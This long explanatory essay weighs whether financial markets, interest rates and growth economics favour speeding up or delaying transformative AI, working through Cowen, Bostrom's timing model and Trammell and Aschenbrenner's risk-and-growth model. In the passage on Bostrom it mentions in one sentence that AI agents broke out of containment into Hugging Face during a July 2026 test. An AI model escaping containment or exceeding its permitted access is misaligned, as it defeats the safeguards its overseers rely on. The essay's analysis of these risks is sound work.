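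He doesn't count the shares people own as evidence of what they believe, since shares earn a normal return even for someone who is totally wrong about AI. Few of the worriers buy put options, and he suspects that deep down they don't expect things to turn out so badly.

Even if he is right about their psychology, that is little evidence about AI. Most Californian homeowners have no earthquake insurance, but that isn't evidence about earthquakes.

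It's also unclear that the puts are a good buy. Suppose a buyer thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone within 20 years, or about 1.1% a year, and expects a market crash to come first in half of those cases. If a put pays 20 times its price in a crash, this added risk raises the expected payout by about 11 cents for every dollar spent. The put is then a bargain if its price matches the ordinary risk of a crash. But sellers of crash insurance usually charge a margin, and if it is more than 11 cents on the dollar, the buyer loses money on average. Insurance can still be worth buying at a loss because it pays when money is most needed, though money is less useful to someone who expects to die soon afterwards.

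### Why the worried own shares

Matthew Yglesias, a columnist who has long campaigned for more housing, replied to Cowen in September 2026 that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him bullish investment advice. He took their advice to buy shares in Nvidia, the chip company, and did well. He didn't take their advice to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in shares, which would also have done well. Some recommend buying large amounts of out-of-the-money call options on share indexes, which are the reverse of Cowen's puts and pay off only if the market rises a lot.

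People worried about AI safety think AI will become transformative and that this brings a real chance of human extinction. Their fear of extinction determines what policies they want, but what they buy depends on the first belief, which they share with the most enthusiastic optimists. For an investor, the opposite of the safety view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing for the worried side that its view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

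This explains why worried people own shares, but not why they don't also own put options, and Cowen had told them to hold both. The explanation is a better answer to his 2024 argument about persuasion. An investor who comes to believe that AI might kill everyone usually also comes to believe that it will be very powerful, and may well buy more Nvidia shares, so the fear can spread without share prices falling.

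The blog Strange Loop Canon gives two common answers to Cowen's question. One is "We bought Nvidia," and the other is that nobody can bet on an event that nobody can foresee. A simpler problem is that anyone who wins a bet on extinction is dead and can't collect. One proposed fix is to pay the worrier now and have them pay back double if humanity is still around on an agreed date. But the worrier can't spend the money freely if they have to be able to repay it, and the other side has to trust them not to. Such a bet is a high-interest loan, and there is already an enormous market in loans.

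### What interest rates can reveal

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that fear of extinction does not affect the relative price of two investments that pay on the same date. If humanity goes extinct before 2030, a put and a bond that both pay in 2030 are equally worthless, so the price of one relative to the other depends only on what investors expect if humanity survives. The fear does change how much people will give up today for any payment in 2030, which is what an interest rate measures.

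Economists have a standard formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), known as the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written as a separate term, it is:

r = ρ + m + θg

- r is the real interest rate on a safe loan.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, meaning how much people prefer having something now to having it later, apart from any risk of dying first.
- m is the yearly hazard rate of extinction, the probability that humanity dies out in a given year if it has not done so before.
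- θ (theta) is aversion to unequal consumption over time. People with a high θ strongly dislike being poor in one decade and rich in the next.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies the rule to AI. People have no reason to save if they expect to be dead, and little reason if they expect to be far richer. Either way there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, the rates are as follows.

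| Growth | No extinction hazard | Hazard of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 13% |

Expectations of rapid growth and of catastrophe both raise the interest rate. A low rate is therefore evidence against both, but a high rate doesn't show which one investors expect. For example, a rate of 5% could mean 2% growth with a 2% hazard, or 4% growth with no hazard. The effect of growth on the rate also depends on θ, for which economists use values from about 0.5 to 5. At a θ of 2, growth of 10% with no hazard would mean a rate of 21%.

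In the essay that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated that growth of 30% a year, a common definition of an AI-driven growth explosion, would push the real interest rate to 31%. The real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. Marginal Revolution promptly shared the argument in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). Those rates are now several years old, but in March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

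The test is much better at detecting an imminent upheaval than a moderate risk spread over decades. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years is a risk of almost 7% a year, which would be hard to miss in a ten-year interest rate. A 10% chance within 30 years is only about 0.35% a year. It would raise the 30-year rate in the example from 3% to 3.35%, and ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can easily move rates that much. A 10% chance of explosive growth over the same 30 years would have practically the same effect, because an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to someone extremely rich. Low rates are therefore evidence against the view that extinction or utopia will arrive within a few years, but much weaker evidence against a 10% risk this century.

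The evidence for the formula is also stronger for growth than for the risk of death. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and forecasts of inflation and growth covering 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates. Nobody has comparable data on extinction. The nearest evidence in their essay is about individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

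Some AI outcomes would not lead to high interest rates. A catastrophe that leaves people alive but poor tends to lower rates, because people save to protect themselves against it. Uncertainty about growth also tends to lower rates. With θ at 1, uncertainty with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in yearly growth would lower the rate by 2 points, enough to offset the effect of a 2% extinction hazard completely, although uncertainty that large would be extraordinary.

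Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that there are different kinds of economic growth, and Chow and colleagues describe two cases in which the kind matters. If AI keeps supplying new goods that people badly want, they might value extra money as much after becoming rich as they did before. And if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, a boom that raises everyone's consumption equally gives them no reason to save less. In both cases a boom would not change interest rates, but fear of extinction would still raise them.

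### Bond yields when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi looked for changes in investors' beliefs when AI news arrived. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they tracked US government bond yields for 30 trading days before and after each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed down for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 days before the release, perhaps because outside experts often get early access.

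To test whether this was luck, the researchers repeated the calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. A movement as large as the one within 15 days of a release would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many kinds of bond. In the longer window the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out luck. They then split the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner, and the figures for the two windows were below 1% and 4%. The fall around the other 13 was small enough to be chance. The pattern kept its direction when the researchers dropped any one, two or three releases, though it sometimes lost statistical significance.

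Yields fell, whereas the Ramsey rule predicts that they should rise if new models make either a boom or extinction seem likelier. An article from MIT Sloan mistakenly reports that bond prices fell, when they rose because yields fell.

Taken literally, a simple model based on the same logic implies that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Neither total is believable, since losing 1.5 points would eliminate most of a normal growth rate. A 2.9-point drop in probability would mean that, before ChatGPT, investors put the chance of an extreme outcome at 2.9% a year or more, which is at least nearly 60% over 30 years. Andrews and Farboodi call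 the model's assumptions implausible and look for other explanations.

One explanation for low interest rates comes from the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose savings set the price of safe bonds may lose out, so they want more protection. The safe interest rate then falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Another possibility is that AI enriches wealthy households, who save much of what they gain and put some of it into bonds. If either explanation is right, rates could be low even when investors expect a boom, which makes the original test much weaker.

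*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that the result also depends on which releases one counts. It studied 47 models, including 23 whose trained weights anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of the closed models, rose by about the same amount around releases of the open ones, and hardly moved when the two groups were pooled. It also found that the direction in which the Metaculus forecast had shifted made no meaningful difference, which conflicts with the later result from Andrews and Farboodi. With so few releases, many of them close together, it's quite possible that some of these patterns will disappear.

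A 2025 Marginal Revolution post, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, answered "No", based on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper that covered 15 AI model releases. Andrews and Farboodi themselves conclude almost the opposite, that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because bonds with no direct connection to AI move when new models appear. The evidence that markets react is fairly good, but nobody has shown what belief causes the reaction, and it certainly doesn't measure how likely investors think extinction is.

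### Why markets might misprice extinction

Market prices reflect the thinking of investors. If few investors have studied the arguments about AI, or if those who have studied them control too little capital to move government bond prices, those prices contain little information about the arguments. Investors also can't learn to price the risk of human extinction from experience, as insurers learn to price hurricanes from repeated losses, because extinction has never happened.

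Traders who spot a wrong price usually correct it because they profit when others catch up. A trader who foresees extinction profits only if other investors become frightened early enough for the trader to use the money, and has to pay for the position until then. In Marginal Revolution, Cowen replies that if markets are bad at pricing such risks, worried people have all the more reason to buy puts. His argument works for a crash that investors have underestimated, but not for extinction that arrives before any crash, because the puts then pay nothing.

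Cowen's request for an investment has a better answer than puts. Chow and colleagues point out that anyone who thinks interest rates are too low can bet that they will rise, or borrow cheaply now and spend the money on something useful, such as AI safety research. Borrowers get the benefit before the catastrophe, and they don't need anyone else to become frightened first. But few people can borrow for 30 years at anything like the government's rate, and those who do must repay the loan if humanity survives.

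## The argument that stagnation is itself a danger

Cowen's advice to go ahead under uncertainty makes sense only if waiting is dangerous too, and market prices can't show whether it is. The danger progress writers name most often is stagnation, a long period of slow growth in productivity and invention. They tend not to separate four claims about it. The first is that slow growth leads to more deaths and lower welfare. The second is that a stagnant society stays exposed to pandemics, climate change and other dangers that better technology could address. The third is that people who no longer expect to get richer start fighting over how wealth is divided, and the fourth is that progress, once it stops, may not start again. Someone could accept any of these claims and reject the rest, and each has different implications for AI.

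### Compound growth

Cowen made the moral case in *Stubborn Attachments*, published in October 2018. He argues that society should maximize sustainable economic growth while respecting human rights, because small differences in growth rates compound into enormous differences in income. Over a century, growth of 2% a year multiplies income about 7 times, and growth of 3% about 19 times. *Stubborn Attachments and Economic Growth*, by byronkking, quotes Cowen's example that if American growth had been one percentage point lower each year from 1870 to 1990, the United States of 1990 would have been no richer than the Mexico of 1990. Advisor Perspectives' *Economic Growth and the Debt We Owe to Our Distant Future* (2018) gives the book's reverse example, in which an extra percentage point of annual growth for 120 years would have made Mexico about 3.3 times as rich.

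The argument depends on caring about the distant future. Economists often discount later benefits, for example by 5% a year. At that rate, one life today would count for as much as 39 billion lives 500 years from now. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, Cowen accepts discounting for a company's cash flow but not for human well-being. He thinks the right rate for well-being is zero, in which case anything that permanently lowers growth is a huge loss to later generations.

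Welfare doesn't rise in proportion to income. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, a century of 3% annual growth brings 4.3 doublings, compared with 2.9 at 2%. The faster growth therefore adds about 50% more well-being than the slower growth, although it leaves income more than two and a half times as high. Cowen answers that happiness surveys understate the value of wealth because they can't include people who died for lack of medicines that hadn't been invented yet. He adds that growth in rich countries helps poor ones, which sell to them and adopt their technology.

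These are good reasons to want growth. But Cowen also told Wiblin that he thinks life can become about twice as good as it is now, and quite a bit longer, and that he doubts it could become a hundred times better. If there is a ceiling like that, reaching it a few years sooner matters much less than how long people stay there. Wiblin asked why anyone should then work on raising the growth rate instead of making sure it never falls to zero. Cowen said that the word "sustainable" already covers this, and that growth and stability usually come together. Earlier drafts of his book had much more on existential risk, which he cut because other books had covered the subject, not because he had changed his mind.

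### Exposure and conflict

Cowen says many societies collapsed because they didn't grow enough to withstand a drought or a stronger neighbour. If the United States stopped growing, he expects that many free countries would collapse, lose their freedom or be taken over, and that a tighter American budget would leave less money for science, including protection against asteroids.

Growth also creates new dangers. Wiblin's example was the Soviet Union under Stalin, which industrialized very fast. Cowen said this was obviously a huge plus on balance, because the Soviets stopped the Nazis. Wiblin replied that someone looking ahead in 1948 might have wished the country had grown more slowly, since it was about to become a nuclear rival. Growth helped against one danger and contributed to another, so we can't tell from a general case for growth whether a particular technology will make people safer.

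On conflict, Wiblin agreed that an end to American growth would be very bad for politics and culture. He thought this showed only that a country needs enough growth to keep people hopeful. Going from 4% a year to 8%, he argued, might not make it more stable. Cowen answered that the United States was nowhere near the point where more growth might stop helping. It was growing at 2.7% in a strong recovery with a large fiscal stimulus, while growth in earlier recoveries had often reached 4% or more. That was a fair answer for America in 2018, but it is less useful to anyone who hopes AI will raise growth several-fold.

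Very fast change has also frightened people in the past. In her emails with Crawford, Collier notes that electrification, cars, plastics and radio mostly date from about the 1880s to 1930, when there were world's fairs and utopians but also fear and a backlash against industry. The optimism about technology that progress writers admire dates from the 1950s, and Collier suspects that it came from stability. She and Cowen offer only historical examples, so the claim that growth keeps the peace is plausible at low growth rates but largely untested at high ones.

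Crawford bases his fear that progress may not restart on the inventive periods that died out before the Industrial Revolution. But those periods depended on small numbers of literate people in a few places, whereas today, if one country gave up research, dozens of others would continue. Cowen himself says that most new ideas don't disappear, which is part of why growth compounds. Even so, people could keep their knowledge but lose the habit of adding to it.

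### Whether progress slowed after 1970

Cowen (2024), in *Was the Great Stagnation originally a problem of human capital?*, dates the recent slowdown, which he calls the Great Stagnation, to the start of the 1970s, when growth in American wages and productivity fell. Growth in both stayed low for more than 40 years, apart from some better periods such as the mid-1990s. He says growth comes in spurts. Fossil fuels and machines gave the world cars, planes and powerful factories, but cars can only be improved so much, and people then have to wait for the next big breakthrough. In 2018 he thought AI might be part of that breakthrough.

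The best argument that growth did not slow compares the supposed stagnation with a longer period. *The Facts of Economic Growth*, by the economist Charles Jones, puts American growth at 2.03% a year from 1870 to 2007 and 1.82% from 1973 to 1995, during the supposed stagnation. Over 22 years, that gap of a fifth of a percentage point leaves people less than 5% poorer than they would otherwise have been. On this view, the fast growth after the Second World War was the exception, and growth returned to normal in the 1970s. Official statistics may also miss the value of free products such as search engines and online maps.

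The fall in productivity growth still looks real despite both points. Income per person can keep rising when productivity slows, for instance because more women take paid jobs, but a shift like that can happen only once. Free products explain the slowdown only if statisticians miss more today than they did when antibiotics and refrigerators were new. But "stagnation" overstates the slowdown. Income that grows by 1.82% a year still doubles in about 38 years, so someone who fears what happens to a society with no growth can't cite America since 1970 as an example.

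Progress writers often blame the slowdown in growth on American rules and attitudes, though several other rich countries slowed down at around the same time. A change in attitudes might have spread across all of them, but American permit laws can't explain a slowdown in France or Italy. Removing those laws could still be worthwhile even if it didn't bring back the growth of the 1960s.

### Nuclear power and the harm done by caution

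Nuclear power is the movements' main example of caution that killed people. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Japan's nuclear stations stopped operating. Germany shut almost half of its reactors immediately and decided to close the rest by 2022.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used hourly power plant data and machine learning to estimate the effects of the closures. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. The researchers estimated the total harm at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) cited their estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. Together these figures imply a value of roughly $8 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value assigned to a life.

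In the published version of the paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) reduced the estimate to between 3 and 8 billion euros a year. They still concluded that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. German consumers also paid more for electricity while most producers made larger profits, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.

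After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. People used less of it for heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, extrapolate from their data to the whole country and find that higher prices probably killed more people within four years than the accident did. They attribute about 1,360 deaths to the accident, of which 1,232 resulted from the evacuation and 130 are projected deaths from radiation.

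The evacuation was also a precaution, so those 1,232 deaths could instead be counted among the harms of caution, which would make caution look much worse, though radiation might have killed more people if nobody had left. Closing reactors in 2012 also couldn't undo an accident in 2011, so the harm from the closures should be compared with the future accidents they prevented. Jarvis and colleagues made that comparison for Germany, and even the largest estimates of the benefit, including savings on waste disposal, were far smaller than the harm.

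The nuclear studies show that caution can kill people without anyone noticing, since death certificates don't list a reactor closure as the cause, but they don't show that caution is usually a mistake. Regulators had decades of operating records for reactors, good evidence on what coal smoke does to lungs, and a rough upper limit on how many people an accident could kill. Nobody has comparable records for an AI more capable than people, and the worst outcome would kill everyone. The German decision also replaced a working technology with a dirtier one, while a pause in frontier AI would leave people using the models they already have.

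Collier, who worries about AI, considers the overregulation of American nuclear power a terrible mistake. She says it happened because reasonable fears about nuclear weapons and fallout spread to power stations. She adds that people who raise the alarm about a real risk can't easily control how strongly others react, and she can imagine people worried about AI making the same kind of mistake.

### From growth in general to the fastest AI

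Because growth compounds, a permanently lower growth rate greatly reduces income over time. A delay has a different effect. The table shows what an income of 1 becomes after a hundred years.

| Path | Income after 100 years |
|---|---|
| 3% growth every year | 19.2 |
| 3% growth, with one year of no growth | 18.7 |
| 3% growth, with ten years of no growth | 14.3 |
| 2% growth every year | 7.2 |

Stopping all growth for a year leaves everyone afterwards about 3% poorer than they would have been. A pause in training frontier models would do less harm, because farms, factories and hospitals would keep improving, and people would keep finding better uses for existing AI. The argument that a pause would lead to the disaster in the bottom row also depends on Crawford's claim that progress may not restart. Restrictions on nuclear power have lasted for decades, which gives that claim some support.

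Most growth doesn't depend on frontier technology. Cowen told Wiblin that when the world economy grows by more than 4% in a year, perhaps one percentage point comes from new technology. The rest comes from better management, better institutions, and more people and capital, much of it in countries such as China and India that use existing technology. If he is right, someone who wants growth has a great deal to work on besides AI, including housing, immigration, trade, and the management of ordinary companies. AI could still raise growth more than all of these, but that is a prediction about AI, and it doesn't follow from the value of growth.

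Cowen was also more cautious about genetic engineering that could redesign human personalities. When Wiblin asked about it, Cowen said that civilization seemed to be on an acceptable path, that this might be a bigger event than nuclear weapons, and that "probably we should be more worried than cheering." He doubted that regulation would keep out the bad versions. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI, and in his 2023 essay he avoids it mainly by denying that the acceptable path is still available.

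### How much safety a year's delay has to buy

The most serious loss from delaying AI is probably the deaths of people waiting for its benefits. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that AI, if it goes well, would end all death on the day it arrives. That is far more than anyone can promise, but it is the assumption most favorable to speed. A year's delay would then result in 60 million deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 82 million expected deaths, or 1% of 8.2 billion. If every life counts equally, people now alive should accept the delay when it reduces the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

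The required reduction is smaller when the danger is large, because some of the 60 million would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk is 20%, the reduction is about 0.6 percentage points, so a year's work would have to bring the risk down to 19.4%. If the risk is 1%, a year's work would have to remove nearly three quarters of it.

The result changes a lot with what AI can do and whom one counts.

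| Assumption | Reduction in risk that justifies one year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would end all death; each living person counts equally | 0.73 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.07 points |
| AI would cure disease but leave lifespans normal; count years of life | 0.27 points |
| AI would end all death; future people count too | 0.05 points |

The third row assumes that a person who dies this year loses 15 years on average, because most people who die are old, and that extinction would take 40 years from the average person. If AI let everyone live for a thousand years or more, an 80-year-old would lose about as much as a child, and the figure would return to about 0.7. The last row uses Cowen's guess that there will be 10 billion people for centuries but not for 50,000 years. At 80 years per life, a thousand years at that population would add 125 billion people.

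### Bostrom's argument for a short wait

Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary ageing and disease. The average person has about 40 years left. If rejuvenation medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, that would rise to about 1,400 years. A gamble with a chance *x* of killing everyone would then increase life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true up to a risk of 97%.

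If medicine adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the share of people who die. On that reading, the model implies that it is acceptable to build an AI that is certain to kill 96% of humanity and gives the survivors 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would accept this, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to such decisions.

His model of timing is more useful because it allows waiting to make AI safer. The best wait, in years, is:

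t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

- p is the chance that AI would kill everyone if people launched it today.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. A fall of 10% a year makes r about 0.105.
- m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before AI arrives, and m₁ the yearly chance afterwards.

The formula amounts to waiting as long as each year's fall in the risk saves more life than that year's ordinary deaths take away. If it gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

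Bostrom sets m₀, the annual risk of death, at 2.5% because a constant risk at that level gives people an average of 40 more years. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.75% of the population each year. The two figures differ because most people are young, and their deaths are decades away. The relevant figure for a short delay is how many people will die during it, which 2.5% overstates about threefold. The middle column below comes from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for safety work that reduces the risk from AI by 10% a year. The last column applies the same formula with m₀ at 0.75%.

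| Risk if launched today | Best wait with 2.5% dying each year | Best wait with 0.75% dying each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |

The last column is too high for the longest waits, since people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age. But at a risk of 20%, the best wait is probably about ten years, far longer than Bostrom's eight months. His other assumptions change the result less. Discounting future years by 3% lengthens the eight months to 2.6 years. If life after AI is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero, and if extra years are also worth less to people who already have many, it rises to 1.1 years.

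Bostrom advises moving quickly until someone has a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety work to go fastest at that stage, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. This is an assumption, though a reasonable one. The plan also requires the system to stay contained during the pause, and containment can fail before deployment, as it did when agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

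Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire, and several are versions of the stagnation argument. A recession might lower people's hopes and lead them to see the world as a battle over limited resources. A temporary halt might also become a permanent ban, especially if it grew out of a political movement against AI. He says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

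Progress writers have said little about the paper. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduced the abstract without comment. Haggstrom reacted much more strongly in *Full speed ahead*. He reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He writes that he is 58 and worried about being killed by AI before he reaches 65. Bostrom's model implies that people like him have less reason to wait than the young do, since the old and the sick are the least likely to survive a delay. They may still not want to hurry, because many care more about their grandchildren than about a few centuries of extra life.

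### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom reached a very different result in 2003, when he counted everyone who might ever live. He argued that even a very long delay in technology could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk. If humanity could last a billion years, each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to a delay of 10 million years, so a decade hardly matters. The 2026 paper leaves this perspective for later work.

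Cowen can't easily ignore the risk of extinction, because his case for growth relies on giving full weight to people in the distant future, who would benefit from compounding growth but lose everything if humanity died out. One possible reply is that human extinction wouldn't end everything valuable. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual case for delay isn't strictly utilitarian and needs further assumptions, for example that the AIs that replaced humans would have no conscious lives that matter. But few people who want faster growth for the sake of their descendants are thinking of AI systems.

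Counting future people still leaves one good reason to hurry, because something else might destroy humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the risk of launching AI against the other dangers that build up during the wait. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could become a rational gamble. In a model of this type, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the AI risk by more than the chance that something else ends civilization that year. Cowen told Wiblin that there was at least a 10% chance of civilization collapsing into violent poverty within a thousand years. Spread evenly, 10% is about 0.01% a year, so a year's delay would need to reduce the AI risk by only about 0.01 percentage points. People who think engineered pandemics have made the world far more dangerous since 2018 should use a higher figure, but it would have to be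 about 70 times higher to match the 0.7-point reduction needed to offset the deaths of living people during a year's delay.

Cowen set a limit on the argument from growth. He told Wiblin that if civilized society has a real chance of ending quite soon, people can no longer decide what to do by looking to the long run, and the right choice is "not about growth maximization." Anyone who uses *Stubborn Attachments* to argue for faster AI must therefore first show, by some other argument, that AI is unlikely to end civilized society soon.

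## Economic models of growth and extinction risk

Faster growth might itself make extinction less likely. Two economists, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, have built the best-known model in which it does.

Aschenbrenner circulated the first version in 2019. Cowen praised it ("Bravo!") in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019) and repeated a rumour that the author was about 17. A popular version followed in *Works in Progress*. Its message, as quoted in Aschenbrenner's *The Risks of Stagnation*, was that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety. Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism, both effective altruist organisations, helped fund the research, and progress writers now use its argument against slowing down.

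Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that speeding up all technology together usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. In the abstract of the latest version, from December 2025, they write instead that the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high." That version is the most relevant to whether speed itself is dangerous, but the equations and simulations below come from the 2024 version.

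### Adding up risk over all time

The model begins with the yearly hazard rate for catastrophes that people cause. In the simplest version, this rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Knowing how to engineer a virus raises the rate, and knowing how to quickly make a vaccine lowers it.

Cumulative risk, *X*, is the sum of the hazard over all future years, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). That chance is about 90% if *X* is 0.1 and 37% if *X* is 1. If the hazard settles at any level above zero, however small, *X* grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

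Because technology passes through each level once, the same total can be worked out level by level:

X = the sum, over all technology levels, of (yearly hazard at that level × years spent there)

Faster progress shortens the time a society spends at each stage of technology without changing the annual risk of catastrophe at that stage. Suppose that risk is 0.1% a year. A society that spends 20 years at the stage has about a 2% chance of catastrophe, while one that spends five years there has about a 0.5% chance.

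But the faster society also reaches the next stage 15 years sooner, and that stage may be more dangerous. Suppose its hazard is 0.5% a year. The table compares a society that spends 20 years in each stage with one that spends five.

| | 20 years per stage | 5 years per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the first 10 years | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Total risk, if complete safety follows the second stage | 11.3% | 3.0% |
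| Risk in the first 20 years, if the second stage never ends | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| Total risk, if the second stage never ends | 100% | 100% |

If the danger ends after the second stage, hurrying cuts the total risk by almost three quarters, even though the first decade is three times as dangerous. If the danger never ends, hurrying doesn't change whether catastrophe happens, but makes it happen sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this, and in slides for an economics meeting in January 2025 they note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

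That is the reverse of Bostrom's position, in which people alive today have reason to hurry and the interests of future generations favor waiting. The positions differ because Bostrom assumes researchers can make AI safer during the wait. In this version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, time spent at a technology level only adds exposure to risk, and nobody learns anything from it.

Stopping altogether is the worst choice in the model because the hazard then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask readers to imagine the world returned to 1924. The yearly hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again, and repeating this enough times would presumably end in disaster.

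### Why richer societies might become safer

Nothing so far explains why the hazard should ever fall. If technology has mostly raised it up to now, speeding up in the hope that it will start to fall is, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit, a "blind hope". They therefore add a planner who can buy safety. People consume a share *x* of what technology makes possible and give up the rest, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous but profitable activities. The hazard becomes:

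δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

- δ (delta) is the yearly hazard, and δ̄ is a constant that sets its overall size.
- α (alpha) measures how fast the hazard rises with technology if people give up nothing more.
- β (beta) measures how fast it falls as people give up consumption.

In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, while halving the share consumed divides it by four. If a society doubles its technology and keeps its consumption constant, the share it consumes halves, and the hazard falls by half overall. A society can lower the hazard this way whenever β is larger than α. If β is smaller, it can become safe only by consuming less and less.

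Whether people would choose this depends on γ (gamma), the same quantity as θ in the interest-rate formula, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the satisfaction people can get from consumption has an upper limit. As they get richer, they gain little from consuming more but could still lose their whole future, so they give up more and more consumption for safety. The hazard first rises with technology and later falls, a pattern called the existential risk Kuznets curve after a similar one that some economists see in pollution. If γ is 1 or lower, the hazard doesn't fall fast enough, and catastrophe is still certain in the end.

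An expected acceleration also leads people to accept stricter safety measures today, because they have more reason to protect a better future.

The simulation begins in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology improves by 2% a year, and the hazard reaches about 0.1% a year by 2024. People give up nothing for safety until roughly 2049, when they start making sacrifices and the hazard begins to fall. The chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the graph clear, so the simulation is not a forecast.

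Still, the simulation gives an idea of how large the effects are. A jump of ten years in every technology at once raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. After the turning point the hazard falls slowly, at a long-run rate of 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. The share consumed falls by at least 1.2% a year, so a century after the turning point people would be consuming less than a third of what their technology allows. That sacrifice is relevant to anyone citing the model against regulation.

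Real governments fall far short of this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly 0.0001% of world output. They think this greatly understates the total sacrifice, because it omits consumption lost to regulation and spending that also serves other purposes. But they also cite work arguing that policy is far from optimal.

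*Summary: High risk, low reward* describes an objection by the philosopher David Thorstad to an earlier version of the model, in which consumption drove the danger. He thought the most worrying risks come from technology, in which case consuming less gives little protection. The 2024 version answers much of this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology. It still assumes that society can buy safety, and nobody knows the value of β for an AI that people can't control.

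Competition is a harder problem. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, points out that countries may pay for war and dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Great powers have nuclear weapons for this sort of reason, and they haven't given them up as they have grown richer. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft thesis, gives slightly more reason for hope. In one of its models, competitors stop racing once they are rich enough, if racing makes them richer. But the outcome is often still worse than a single planner would choose, and competing teams may spend too little on safety.

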